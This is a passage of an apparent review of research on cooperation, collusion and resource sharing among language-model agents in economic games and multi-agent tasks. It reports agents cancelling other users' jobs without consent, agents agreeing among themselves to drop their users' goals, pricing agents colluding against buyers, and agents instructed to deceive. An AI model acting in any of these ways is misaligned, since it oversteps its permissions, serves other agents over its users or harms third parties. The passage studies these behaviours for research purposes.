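15 − 2x_1 − x_2 − θx_2 = 0, so θ = (15 − 2x_1 − x_2) / x_2.

If both agents have the same weight θ, each produces 15/(3 + θ). When θ is 0, each produces the Nash equilibrium quantity of 5, and when θ is 1, each produces the socially optimal 3.75.

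In round 2, agent 1 chose 4 after seeing agent 2 produce 5, so its θ was (15 − 8 − 5)/5, or 0.4. By round 5, both agents had a θ of 1. The output of 4.5 in round 9 gives a θ of 0.6, and the best reply in the last round gives a θ of 0.

The full model has another weight, γ, which penalises differences between the agents' outputs. Each move provides one equation for two unknown weights, so the researchers must assume one to calculate the other. For agent 1's response to the forced defection, they set θ to 0 and obtained a γ of 1, but a return to the Nash output of 5 would explain the same move. After agent 2's forced cut to 2.5, they report a θ of 1 and a γ of 0, but with that γ the formula gives a θ of 2.

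The proposed rule for how the weight θ changes over time also fits poorly, so although θ is a convenient description of a single move, the rule doesn't predict the next one. The rule limits θ to the share of rounds remaining after the previous move. In a ten-round game, the limit is 0.6 in round 5 and 0.2 in round 9, but the fitted values are 1 and 0.6.

### What the prompts told the agents

Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round and ignore later rounds played their best replies and converged to the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total payoff over all rounds changed their moves slowly, and their final moves depended on their random first moves. When the prompt did not specify a time horizon, play was unstable and varied greatly between models.

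The prompt that produced cooperation in the bidding game went much further. In that game, each agent receives capacity in proportion to its bid and pays what it bid. If two agents each value the whole capacity at 2, both bid 0.5 at the Nash equilibrium and each earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the capacity but earns 0.9.

The prompt included this point under the heading "Key Insight for Collaboration", along with advice to signal cooperation by bidding well below the Nash equilibrium, to match low bids, and to punish exploitation with a high bid. In one run, agent 1 bid 0.1 and its opponent bid 0.2. Agent 1 earned about 0.57 and cited the "Key Insight" in its reasoning before deciding to stay at 0.1.

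Following this advice takes some restraint, because an agent facing a bid of 0.1 could earn about 1.21 by bidding 0.35. The result shows that Gemini Pro can carry out a cooperative plan despite a temptation to cheat. It is weak evidence that agents "tend to cooperate", as Yao and colleagues put it, because the prompt gave them the goal, the reason for it and the strategy. The paper prints the cooperative prompt only for the bidding game, so it is unclear how much advice the Cournot agents had when they cut their output from 5 to 3.75.

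The bidding result comes from only three runs of ten rounds, and the Cournot path appears to come from just one run. Yao and colleagues write that other models with long context windows behaved similarly, but give no figures.

In games with more than two agents, cooperation depended on the agents seeing each other's individual moves. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically and did not approach the best joint outcomes. The researchers take this to suggest that a notion of fairness is built into the models, because an agent needs only the total to calculate its own payoff. But an agent that sees only the total cannot match a low bidder or tell who cheated, so it cannot follow the advice in the prompt. These agents also didn't know how many others were playing, which made it harder to work out a fair share.

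Games in which the two agents had slightly different values of *b* provide better evidence for a concern with fairness. The group would have earned most if the agent with the higher *b* had produced everything, but the agents continued to act alike. Once the difference was large, they switched abruptly to selfish best replies.

### Kantian equilibrium

The bidding prompt's argument that everyone gains if all lower their bids by the same factor resembles the reasoning behind economist John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, in which no player would want everyone to change their actions in the same way. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, no player would gain by changing their own action alone. When all players are alike, Bharadwaj and colleagues use the simplest version of Kantian equilibrium, the action that each player would want everyone to take. In the Cournot game, if both agents produce *x*,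 each earns *x*(15 − 2*x*), which is highest at *x* = 3.75, so the Kantian equilibrium is also the social optimum.

When players start from different actions, changing them "in the same way" can mean multiplying every output by the same factor or adding the same amount to each. With multiplication, any two outputs that add up to 7.5 are a Kantian equilibrium, including 5 and 2.5. With addition, only 3.75 each qualifies. Roemer distinguishes this kind of cooperation from altruism, because a Kantian player may care only about its own payoff. Kundu and colleagues reach a similar result in their similarity model when an agent is certain that the others will copy any change it makes.

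A Kantian player and an altruistic one behave identically when both Cournot agents cooperate. The two forced moves in the experiment can separate them.

| Agent 2's forced output | Selfish reply (θ = 0) | Altruistic reply (θ = 1) | Kantian output | What agent 1 produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.625 | 4.69 | 1.88 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

None of the three rules fits both rows. Agent 1 acted more like a conditional cooperator, which restrains itself unless the other player has just cheated.

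Unconditional Kantian players are easy to exploit, like the forgiving policy in the fishery. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that an agent could test whether the others are Kantian and switch to a best response if they are not. Sloev and Lianos, in *Strategy Rescaling and the Stability of Kantian Optimization*, prove that the results of the multiplicative version depend on how players measure their actions. They propose a scale that removes the free-rider's advantage.

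Samoylenko tested the idea on language models in *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper. The agents shared limited computing resources in a tragedy-of-the-commons game. Some were prompted to maximise their own payoff and others to reason in a Kantian way. Agents could reproduce Kantian reasoning, with several qualifications, but the results depended on how the prompt described it, and weaker models appeared more effective in some cases. Like the fishery simulations with universalization prompts, the experiment tests only whether agents can use this reasoning when prompted.

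### When restraint is collusion

The payoff x_i(15 − X) could describe two fleets on a lake or two firms that sell a product at a price of 15 − X. When the firms cut their output from 5 to 3.75 each, the price rises from 5 to 7.5.

| | 5 each | 3.75 each | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' total profit | 50 | 56.25 | +6.25 |
| Buyers' gain (value of the goods minus the price paid) | 50 | 28.125 | −21.875 |

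The firms gain much less than their customers lose. In the bidding game, the agents gain exactly what the seller of the capacity loses. If both agents lower their bids from 0.5 to 0.1, they save 0.8 in total and the seller receives 0.8 less. Yao and colleagues' social optimum counts only the agents' payoffs, not these losses.

Economists who study markets therefore call the same behaviour collusion. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) uses a Cournot game of this form and an index that is 0 at the Nash profit and 1 at the highest joint profit. On this index, the pair at 3.75 scores 1, or "full collusion". *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) defines collusion as undesired cooperative behaviour, and lists how to separate it from beneficial cooperation as an open problem.

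Experiments with sellers also give better evidence about what agents do without advice to cooperate. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), pairs of GPT-4 agents chose output and investment for 300 rounds. In nine runs, some agents cut output to about half the Nash level, and average prices ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the Nash price. Against programs that played the Nash equilibrium or a best response, GPT-4 settled at the Nash output in every run, so its lower output against a copy of itself was probably not just a failure to find the best quantity.

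Deshpande and Jacobson call the restraint deliberate, partly because the agents also invested close to the optimal amount. The investment result is weaker evidence, because the best investment was always the maximum allowed, which was easier to find than the best output. In markets with five firms of different sizes, the four largest limited their output while the smallest produced more than its Nash output and sometimes more than doubled its Nash profit, much like the outsiders in the coalition model of Gilles and colleagues.

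Small changes in prompt wording also affect prices. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated an earlier experiment in which two agents set prices, this time with DeepSeek-V3.1. Both prompts asked for maximum long-run profit. Prices ended above the Nash level in 76% of 21 runs when the prompt warned against undermining profitability, compared with 29% when it encouraged exploration and mentioned that lower prices increase sales.

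Telling agents not to collude may have little effect. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran 90 Cournot markets under each of three sets of rules. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without intervention, and a ban in the prompt did not reliably reduce it. A system that monitored the market and enforced penalties reduced the rate to 5.6%.

Kantian reasoning need not protect buyers either. Sellers who ask what would happen if all sellers raised their prices will arrive at the monopoly price. But in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on choices that balance self-interest with a Kantian concern, and in a two-seller market these agents charged less than both the original model and a version trained to be selfish. With a prompt that emphasised competition, they even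 priced below the Nash level. Perhaps the agents applied the Kantian question to buyers as well as sellers, or perhaps the training made them generous in a way that has little to do with Kantian equilibrium.

The law often permits human firms to coordinate on high prices if they do so without an agreement. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that this tolerance rests on the assumption that such coordination is difficult and unstable, which may not be true of AI agents. Critics reply that the experiments use simplified markets, and that stricter rules would hold machines to a higher standard than people.

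## Simulated populations in which successful strategies are copied

In most of the experiments so far, a model chose every move itself, which becomes expensive in large groups. Willis and colleagues instead ask models to write complete strategies in advance, then simulate a population in which users copy the choices of those who earn more.

### Strategies written as code

The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model read the rules of a game and described a strategy in ordinary language. The prompt asked for either a collective or a selfish strategy, with four synonyms for each, such as "altruistic" and "opportunistic". The same model then turned its description into Python code that chooses between two moves. This produced 512 programs for each combination of model, instruction and game, or 9,216 in total.

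A game lasts 20 rounds. After each round, a program is given the number of other players that cooperated, but not which ones. A game with 256 players involves 5,120 moves, and none of them requires another query to a model. People can also read and test the code before using it.

However, a program can react to the others only in ways that its model wrote into the code, so it can't correct a mistaken strategy during play. The researchers discarded code that crashed but kept code with faulty strategic logic. In the fishery simulation by Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, agents imitate peers who earn more but still choose their moves each round.

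The paper prints the public goods program closest to the average of each set. Claude's collective program contributes in round 1 and keeps contributing as long as at least half of the others do. If fewer than half do, it contributes with a probability that falls to 25%. GPT's selfish program free-rides in the first two rounds and the last. In between, it contributes only after at least two rounds in which most of the others did, and after two bad rounds in a row it free-rides for the rest of the game. The table shows what these two programs earn in groups of four with a doubled pot.

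| Collective programs (Claude) | Selfish programs (GPT) | Each collective program earns | Each selfish program earns | Welfare efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 40 | – | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 38.5 | 41.5 | 96% |
| 1 | 3 | 17.1 on average | 22.9 on average | 7% |
| 0 | 4 | – | 20 | 0% |

The selfish program always earns more than the collective programs in its group, but an all-selfish group earns half as much as an all-collective one.

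### Equilibria with a known last round

The programs have access to the number of rounds, so the only equilibrium outcome in the public goods game is that nobody ever contributes. Each contribution adds 1 to the group's total, so welfare efficiency is the share of moves that are contributions, which is 0 in this equilibrium.

In the renewable-stock game, the only equilibrium outcome is collapse in round 1, which also scores 0. This holds for 64 players as well as for four, because with 64, a player who holds back in the next-to-last round recovers less than 5% of what they give up.

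In the collective-risk game, at least half the players must contribute. The equilibrium in which exactly half contribute in every round scores 100%, while the one in which nobody contributes scores 14% with four players and 24% with 64.

### Welfare as the selfish share grows

The researchers mixed each model's collective and selfish programs in every proportion, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

In the public goods game, welfare under Claude and GPT fell sharply once the collective share dropped to around 40%. Groups with mostly selfish GPT programs earned close to the minimum. Gemini did much better. Even its entirely selfish groups kept welfare fairly high, largely because its selfish programs were more likely to contribute in the first round.

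In the collective-risk game, all three models did best when about half of the programs were collective. Groups with a larger collective share contributed too much. Welfare was high once the collective share reached about 40% for Claude, 45% for GPT and 50% for Gemini.

Gemini's results in the renewable-stock game depended heavily on group size. With four players, Gemini achieved good welfare in every mixture. With 64, even a group of only collective programs reached just 50% efficiency. Claude's and GPT's collective programs did well among themselves at every size, so large groups alone do not explain Gemini's failure. When the instruction used the word "collective" in this game, all three models wrote strategies that resembled their selfish strategies more than those they wrote for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

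In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Willis and colleagues reported as their main result that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. The May version compares three current models and does not test that trend.

### How users copy one another

The simulated population has 512 users, each with a model and an instruction. In every generation, the simulation sorts them into random groups until each has played four games. Each user then compares their payoff with a randomly chosen peer's and may copy that peer's model and instruction. The probability of copying follows the same formula as in the collective-risk selection experiment, except that the peer's payoff advantage is multiplied by β, which sets the strength of selection. Payoffs run from 0, the lowest a player could earn, to 1, the highest. The main experiment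 uses β = 1, so the probability of copying is 50% when payoffs are equal and only 73% when the peer has the largest possible advantage.

In the public goods example, a user whose collective program earned 38.5 points would have a 52% chance of copying the selfish program that earned 41.5. A user from the entirely selfish group, who earned 20 points, would have a 62% chance of copying a user from the entirely collective group, who earned 40. Differences between groups can therefore outweigh the selfish program's advantage within a group.

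The researchers assume that people can share their model and instruction but not the code, so users who switch draw a new program at random from the set that matches their new model and instruction. In each generation, a user's model also has a 0.25% chance of changing at random, and so does the instruction. The researchers ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations for each game and group size, and averaged the results over the last 100 generations.

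### End states for groups of 4 and 64

| Game | Group size | Welfare efficiency | Users with collective instruction | Most common combination | Efficiency in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 65% | 40% | Gemini, selfish (27%) | 0% |
| Public goods | 64 | 4% | 11% | GPT, selfish (65%) | 0% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 57% | 18% | GPT, selfish (38%) | 14% or 100% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 23% | 9% | GPT, selfish (80%) | 24% or 100% |
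| Renewable stock | 4 | 91% | 56% | Gemini, collective (43%) | 0% |
| Renewable stock | 64 | 15% | 19% | Claude, selfish (38%) | 0% |

These end states are attractors, mixtures around which the population settles under the assumed copying rule, and they need not be Nash equilibria. With 64 players, the public goods and collective-risk populations end up close to the equilibrium in which nobody contributes. But the renewable-stock population with groups of four scores 91%, although the game's only equilibrium outcome scores 0. Users can choose only among six combinations of model and instruction, so they cannot switch to the program that would earn the most against the others.

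The end states aren't forecasts either; Willis and colleagues describe their analysis as "structural rather than predictive". Real users may be loyal to a brand, face switching costs, or care about something other than payoffs. The simulation also doesn't estimate how long a real population would take to reach an end state.

### Why small groups do better

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in the public goods and renewable-stock games to group selection. Small groups are more likely to consist entirely of collective users, and if those groups earn much more than the rest, users in other groups copy them.

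This requires programs that respond to what others do. When groups form at random, the groupmates of a player who always contributes give the same amount on average as those of a player who never does. In a four-player public goods game, the contributor therefore earns 0.5 less per round than the non-contributor, however many contributors the population has.

Suppose instead that some players contribute in round 1 and afterwards only if everyone contributed in the previous round, while the rest never contribute. The conditional contributors lose a little in the first round of a mixed group but gain 1 in each of the other 19 rounds when grouped only with each other. In groups of four, they earn more on average than free-riders once they make up about 30% of the population. In groups of 64, they need to make up about 95%, because a single free-rider ends cooperation for the other 63. The same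 kind of advantage helped contributors spread in the repeated game in *CoopEval*.

The larger group also weakens the incentive to contribute, because a contributor gets back half of each coin with four players but only a thirty-second with 64. A multiplier of 32 would restore the return to a half, but conditional contributors would still need to make up about 89% of the population. In this example, the difficulty of forming a fully cooperative group matters more than the lower return.

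Real programs are more forgiving, so these thresholds are only illustrations. But one robustness check supports the explanation based on conditional play. When users played 16 games per generation instead of four, luck in the draw of groups mattered less, but the end states barely changed. Collective users in small groups therefore did not depend on a few lucky draws.

Selection favoured the collective instruction less than the welfare figures suggest. If payoffs had no effect, random changes would keep its share at 50% on average. In the public goods game with groups of four, its share was 40%, and stronger selection (β = 4) reduced it to 18%, with an efficiency of 49%. In the renewable-stock game, stronger selection reduced the share from 56% to 12% but raised welfare to 94%. In that population, 87% of users had Gemini with the selfish instruction, whose programs preserve the stock in small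 groups, so most of the cooperation came from programs written under a selfish instruction.

In the collective-risk game, collective programs often contribute when the group has already met its threshold. A player who stops contributing in such a group gains 1 without harming anyone, so selection favours programs that stop. Small groups still do better than large ones (57% compared with 23%), even though few users have the collective instruction.

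Group size and population size are separate variables. Huynh and colleagues found that a larger population could favour models that reach the target, but they kept the groups at six players. Here, the population stays at 512 while the groups grow.

Researchers can also reward group performance directly. *Group-level selection avoids the tragedy of the commons* (2020), a study without language models, makes an agent's reproductive success depend partly on its group's average payoff. When the group's average didn't count, cooperation began to evolve only at a multiplier of 5. The required multiplier fell as the group's average counted for more. If fitness is a weighted average of own and group payoff, contributing in the doubled-pot game raises an agent's fitness when the group's average has more than two thirds of the weight with four players, or more than 98% with 64.

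### Prompts that change as they spread

The users in these simulations copy a fixed instruction, but in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), the instruction's wording evolves. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a slightly different system prompt, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Every answer earned 100 units. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes were free but each token of output cost 1 unit. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable agents.

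| Averages over ten runs | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost 500 | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Each token costs 1 | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents did not know the payment rules and received no feedback, so they could not have been responding to incentives. Selection still changed the population. In the second market, which did not pay for accuracy, selection favored shorter answers, and accuracy collapsed because those answers contained less working. This population had not reached a best response by the end either. The average agent was still using 160 tokens and losing 60 units per round, and it would have earned more with a shorter answer.

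This market has no shared resource, but its third condition is relevant to experiments on cooperation. In that condition, the program replaced two random agents per round and copied random prompts. Accuracy still appeared to rise, although the change was not statistically significant with ten runs. A model that rewrites prompts may shift them in some direction even without selection.

Pilgrim and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes lacked such a control. In that experiment, agents repeatedly decided how much to donate to one another, and the higher-earning half of each generation advised the next. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents and did not rise reliably among Gemini 1.5 agents. These changes could reflect either selection or the way each model rewrites strategies.

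In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on different networks, which determined who played whom. Their strategies were written in English, French or Hindi. Cooperation persisted over 100 generations in every language and network, but its stability depended heavily on the network's structure.

### Programs that read each other

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) let agents submit programs that, unlike those in Willis and colleagues' games, receive the opponent's code as input. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player could gain by submitting a different program.

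This can make cooperation an equilibrium even in a single round. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Each gets 3, and a player who submits anything else gets at most 1 because the other program defects. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

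Models first need to understand code well enough to predict what it will do. The researchers gave them 239 programs written by people and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and class names removed, and 84% with all names scrambled. The test doesn't show whether models can recognise a program that retaliates, because the correct answer is the same for a program that always cooperates and one that copies its opponent's last move.

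In the main experiment, pairs of agents running on Kimi-K2 wrote programs for ten successive ten-round matches, and saw the opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers ran each pairing ten times. An agent's goal was either to maximise its payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to use deception where it helped. The pairs played either the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour.

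The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. The programs themselves read the opponent's code most in the first match and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents moved towards simple programs that reciprocate the opponent's past moves and can work without access to its code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated which goals would spread if goals with above-average payoffs became more common. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive goal, depending on its starting mixture.

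The researchers call the results approximate program equilibria, but the calculation compares only three goals, not all the programs an agent could submit. For example, two programs that start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move earn 30 each over ten rounds. A version that defects in round 10 would earn 32 against the same opponent, so the pair is not an equilibrium of a single match, although the prospect of another match might deter an agent from switching.

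Both games also have only two players. In a commons with 64 users, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would cooperate only if the other 63 users ran the same code, so a single user with different code would end cooperation for everyone.

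## Agents that share resources while doing ordinary tasks

In the games so far, researchers gave agents fixed rules and a limited set of moves. An agent doing an ordinary task receives a request in everyday language and has to find out what is scarce and who else wants it. Game results help predict how a model will act in such tasks only if it behaves similarly in both settings.

### From six games to science reports

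Kumar and colleagues tested this with the 41 models that played their collective-risk dilemma. Each model also played five other games, normally with ten players in two groups of five:

- In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort any player chooses. Any shared level of effort is an equilibrium, and the highest is best for all.
- In the common-pool game, tokens left in the pool triple and benefit everyone, but each player always earns more by taking the maximum.
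- A second version of that game lets players pay to punish members of their own group.
- In the public goods game, players keep their tokens or put them in a pool for their own group or for everyone. Keeping them all is the only equilibrium.
- In the O-ring game, players withdraw resources at their own expense to do their part of a job, and nobody gets a reward unless both groups produce enough.

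A model's score in each game is its average move, such as the number of tokens it takes.

The same models then analysed datasets and wrote scientific reports. Each project had four teams of two or three agents, and all four teams paid for their tokens from a shared budget of $0.50 to $10. GPT-5.4-mini graded the reports on scales from 0 to 1. The table shows how the grades differ between an average model and one that is a standard deviation above average in a game, after controlling for model size and benchmark scores.

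| Higher game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, weakest-link | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Tokens taken, common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (unclear) |
| Tokens taken, with punishment | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Contribution, collective risk | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Withdrawal, O-ring | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Contribution to own group, public goods | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

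Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative profiles predict team performance, but more cooperation doesn't consistently predict better performance. In the weakest-link, public goods and two common-pool games, more cooperation is associated with a better grade in only 4 of 12 cases. A model that took one standard deviation more than average from the shared pool in both common-pool games would be predicted to score 0.13 higher on quality and 0.35 higher on completeness, but slightly lower on accuracy.

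Only O-ring withdrawal clearly lowers all three grades. The researchers treat low withdrawal as conserving a shared resource, but players also pay for what they withdraw. If all ten withdraw 6, both groups just reach the target and each player earns 14. Withdrawing less would make everyone fail, while withdrawing more would cost a player extra for the same reward. Withdrawing 6 each is therefore the social optimum and a Nash equilibrium, and a model that withdraws 9 or 10 has more likely miscalculated than acted selfishly.

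The full statistical model accounts for about 30% of the variation in accuracy and completeness and 53% in quality, but benchmark scores and task type contribute to those figures. Each model has only one score per game. The analysis uses 3,473 combinations of model and condition without allowing for other differences between the 41 models, so its estimates are probably less precise than they appear. The researchers describe the result as an association, since some unmeasured ability could improve both game play and reports. When they prompted agents to consider what others were thinking, play moved closer to the social optimum, but the reports did not clearly improve in accuracy or quality.

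The projects were also a weak test of how agents share a scarce resource, because all the agents had the same goal and the budget was seldom tight. At the study's token prices, an average run cost about $0.20 for the median model and more than $0.50, the smallest budget, for only two of the 41 models. Budget size had no detectable effect on any grade. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether a model that free-rides in a public goods game would also overspend a scarce budget, leaving less for the other agents.

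### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents working for several users who shared resources that could not satisfy everyone. It tested up to five models in each of four settings. Two of the models came from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two from OpenAI (the terra and sol versions of GPT-5.6), and the fifth was Qwen3.8-max. In one condition, a single agent, the coordinator, served all the users. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other.

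| Shared resource | Users | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight token budget | 4–16 | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software testing time before a release | 4 | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar, facts in one call | 17–52 | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinic calendar, facts in several calls | 17–52 | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
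| Group order or booking | 4–16 | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

The first two rows give the value of completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic rows give the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. The last row gives the share of runs in which the order or booking met one user's particular request.

Like the planner in the energy study, the coordinator makes decisions for the whole group, but its performance is not an upper limit for teams. It is a model that can make mistakes, and some teams beat it once they had better instructions. A team that does worse than the coordinator has not necessarily played a Nash equilibrium. Even unselfish agents could do worse, because they have to pass on their users' requests, while the coordinator starts with all of them. Testing for an equilibrium would also require each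 user's payoffs, but the agents received only the requests, not the values that the researchers used for scoring.

### A token budget that runs out overnight

One scenario that the paper prints in full allows a rough version of this test. Four users have jobs that together need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's jobs provide evidence for an executive review, Viktor's are for a research paper, Omar's are routine checks, and Rosa's are for an experiment that can wait until Friday. The jobs start automatically. At their planned speed, they use about 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget in a little over five hours. The quickest job takes more than seven hours, so if no agent intervenes, nobody gets anything.

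But doing nothing is not an equilibrium, because an agent that cared only about its own user's results would have had good reason to act. Nadia's agent could raise one of her jobs from one worker to ten, which would finish it in about 90 minutes. It could also cancel other users' jobs, because the system does not check who owns them.

The users' interests also conflicted less than one would guess from the total demand of 288 million tokens. Omar and Rosa both said that their agents could drop or postpone their jobs, which made up 162 million of those tokens. But the remaining jobs need 126 million, and at their planned speed they would still exhaust the budget before any of them finished. As in a collective-risk dilemma, restraint that falls just short of what the group needs may achieve nothing, so someone has to add up the demand and decide what else to cut.

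Agents in large teams often took no action at all. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. Larger teams also scored lower, and their lower scores were associated with lower participation, later starts and especially more tokens spent on jobs that never finished. Teams whose agents could not communicate did even worse, reaching 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

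GPT and Qwen agents stopped other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. This interference may not have been selfish play, since runs with it usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because it left more of the budget for jobs that could still finish. Sonnet 5 judged whether the owners had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones.

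Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. Part of this gain probably came from clearer instructions, because the researchers warned the lead against equal shares but ended the coordinator's prompt with "Do your best for everyone."

In the software-release setting, a lead without such guidance made results worse. In the hardest scenario, four code changes needed 130 minutes of testing but only 105 were available, so the best plan was to drop one. Opus 5 teams achieved 65% of the best possible value without a lead and 38% with one. They reached 97% when the agents knew the release manager's order of priority. Sonnet 5 teams reached only 67% with the order alone, but 95% when the last owner in line also had instructions to stand down. The 97% and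 95% figures come from only five runs each. Each user wanted their own change in the release, so their interests conflicted, but the agents mostly accepted a ranking once they had one.

### Facts and messages that arrive too late

The clinic's calendar is full, so an agent that books an urgent patient must move a routine appointment. In one scenario, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls to postpone next week's test. His daughter later calls another agent about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has put him on an antibiotic, so he needs the test today. When the relevant facts came in separate calls like these, GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded 57% of the time and the coordinator 93%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the figures were 93% and 97%. For this model, the teams' shortfall came mostly from failing to combine information.

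Opus 5's teams had a different problem. They trailed the coordinator by 12 points even when the facts arrived together. When the facts were scattered, at least one agent eventually had all the facts about the patient in 80% of the cases where the team failed to book in time. The agents often chose a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Removing the messaging tool raised Opus 5's success rate from 69.5% to 81.0%, though agents could still share information through patient notes.

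Telling teams to take routine slots, act on second-hand information and book before ending a call raised the success rate to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both rates were higher than the coordinators', but the coordinators did not get these instructions. The researchers had also screened the scenarios so that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed 80% of the time, which may have favoured the coordinator in the original comparison.

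The group orders are the clearest evidence that selfishness alone does not explain the agents' behavior, because many of the requests were offers to sacrifice something. In one scenario, a man with celiac disease asks his colleagues not to spend their $92 dinner budget on expensive gluten-free dishes for him. Ignoring his request leaves less money for everyone else's food.

The agent that placed the order often had not seen the request. Another agent had sent the request in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but it was in the ordering agent's context in only 47% to 67%, because messages waited until the ordering agent finished its current turn. The researchers reran failed Claude runs with a rule that blocked checkout until the ordering agent had read its messages. With the rule, the order met the request in 73% of Opus 5 runs and 62% of Sonnet 5 runs, compared with 46% and 30% in reruns without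 it. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference.

However, late messages do not explain every failure. Even when the ordering agent had the request in its context, the group respected it only 56% to 68% of the time. In 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request.

### Several agents in one codebase

Shared codebases pose a similar problem, even when no resource runs out. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), one agent with access to the correct tests passed 98% of cases with contradictory requirements. Agents that worked in parallel, each knowing only its own requirement, passed 38%. Letting one agent finish before the next began recovered much of the loss at a similar cost, but this would be impractical for hundreds of agents. The requirements were the same,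 so the difference suggests that the agents failed because they lacked information, not because of their incentives.

Agents can also settle a real conflict. A LessWrong post about Anthropic's *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* describes several copies of Claude Mythos 5 with conflicting goals for one codebase. They agreed to hold a tournament for the best-performing application, and the losers gave up control of the code. The agents cooperated with each other, but the losers abandoned what their users had asked for, so whether the outcome counts as cooperative depends on whether the payoffs are those of the agents or their users.

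### Crawlers on small code-hosting sites

Outside experiments, the best-documented cases involve crawlers that download web pages to collect text for language models. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (2025), DeVault reported spending 20% to 100% of his time in any given week limiting the damage these crawlers did to SourceHut, the code-hosting site he founded. Crawlers also led a developer to decide against rebuilding a self-hosted code server and to rely on larger hosting sites instead (*Thank you, AI*, 2026).

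On a social network for Linux developers, K. Ryabitsev-Prime compared excessive web crawling to overfishing and overgrazing. The comparison fits in that crawler operators do not pay for the servers they overload, although a server, unlike a fish stock, can recover as soon as the traffic stops. People usually decide how fast a crawler runs, so the overload is not evidence of how language models behave in a commons.

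These cases also cannot show whether the operators are playing a Nash equilibrium, because outsiders do not know what a page is worth to each operator or what an operator would lose by crawling more slowly. An operator may gain nothing by slowing down if rivals would use up the spare capacity anyway. But if a site fails before the crawler has finished, the operator may have hurt its own interests through poor programming.

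Poor communication is a less likely explanation where sites publish their rules. SourceHut's terms already allowed automated downloads only for certain purposes, such as archiving and open-access research. Ryabitsev-Prime also described traffic that came from thousands of addresses and was labeled as ordinary browser traffic, which suggests that some operators were trying to avoid being blocked.

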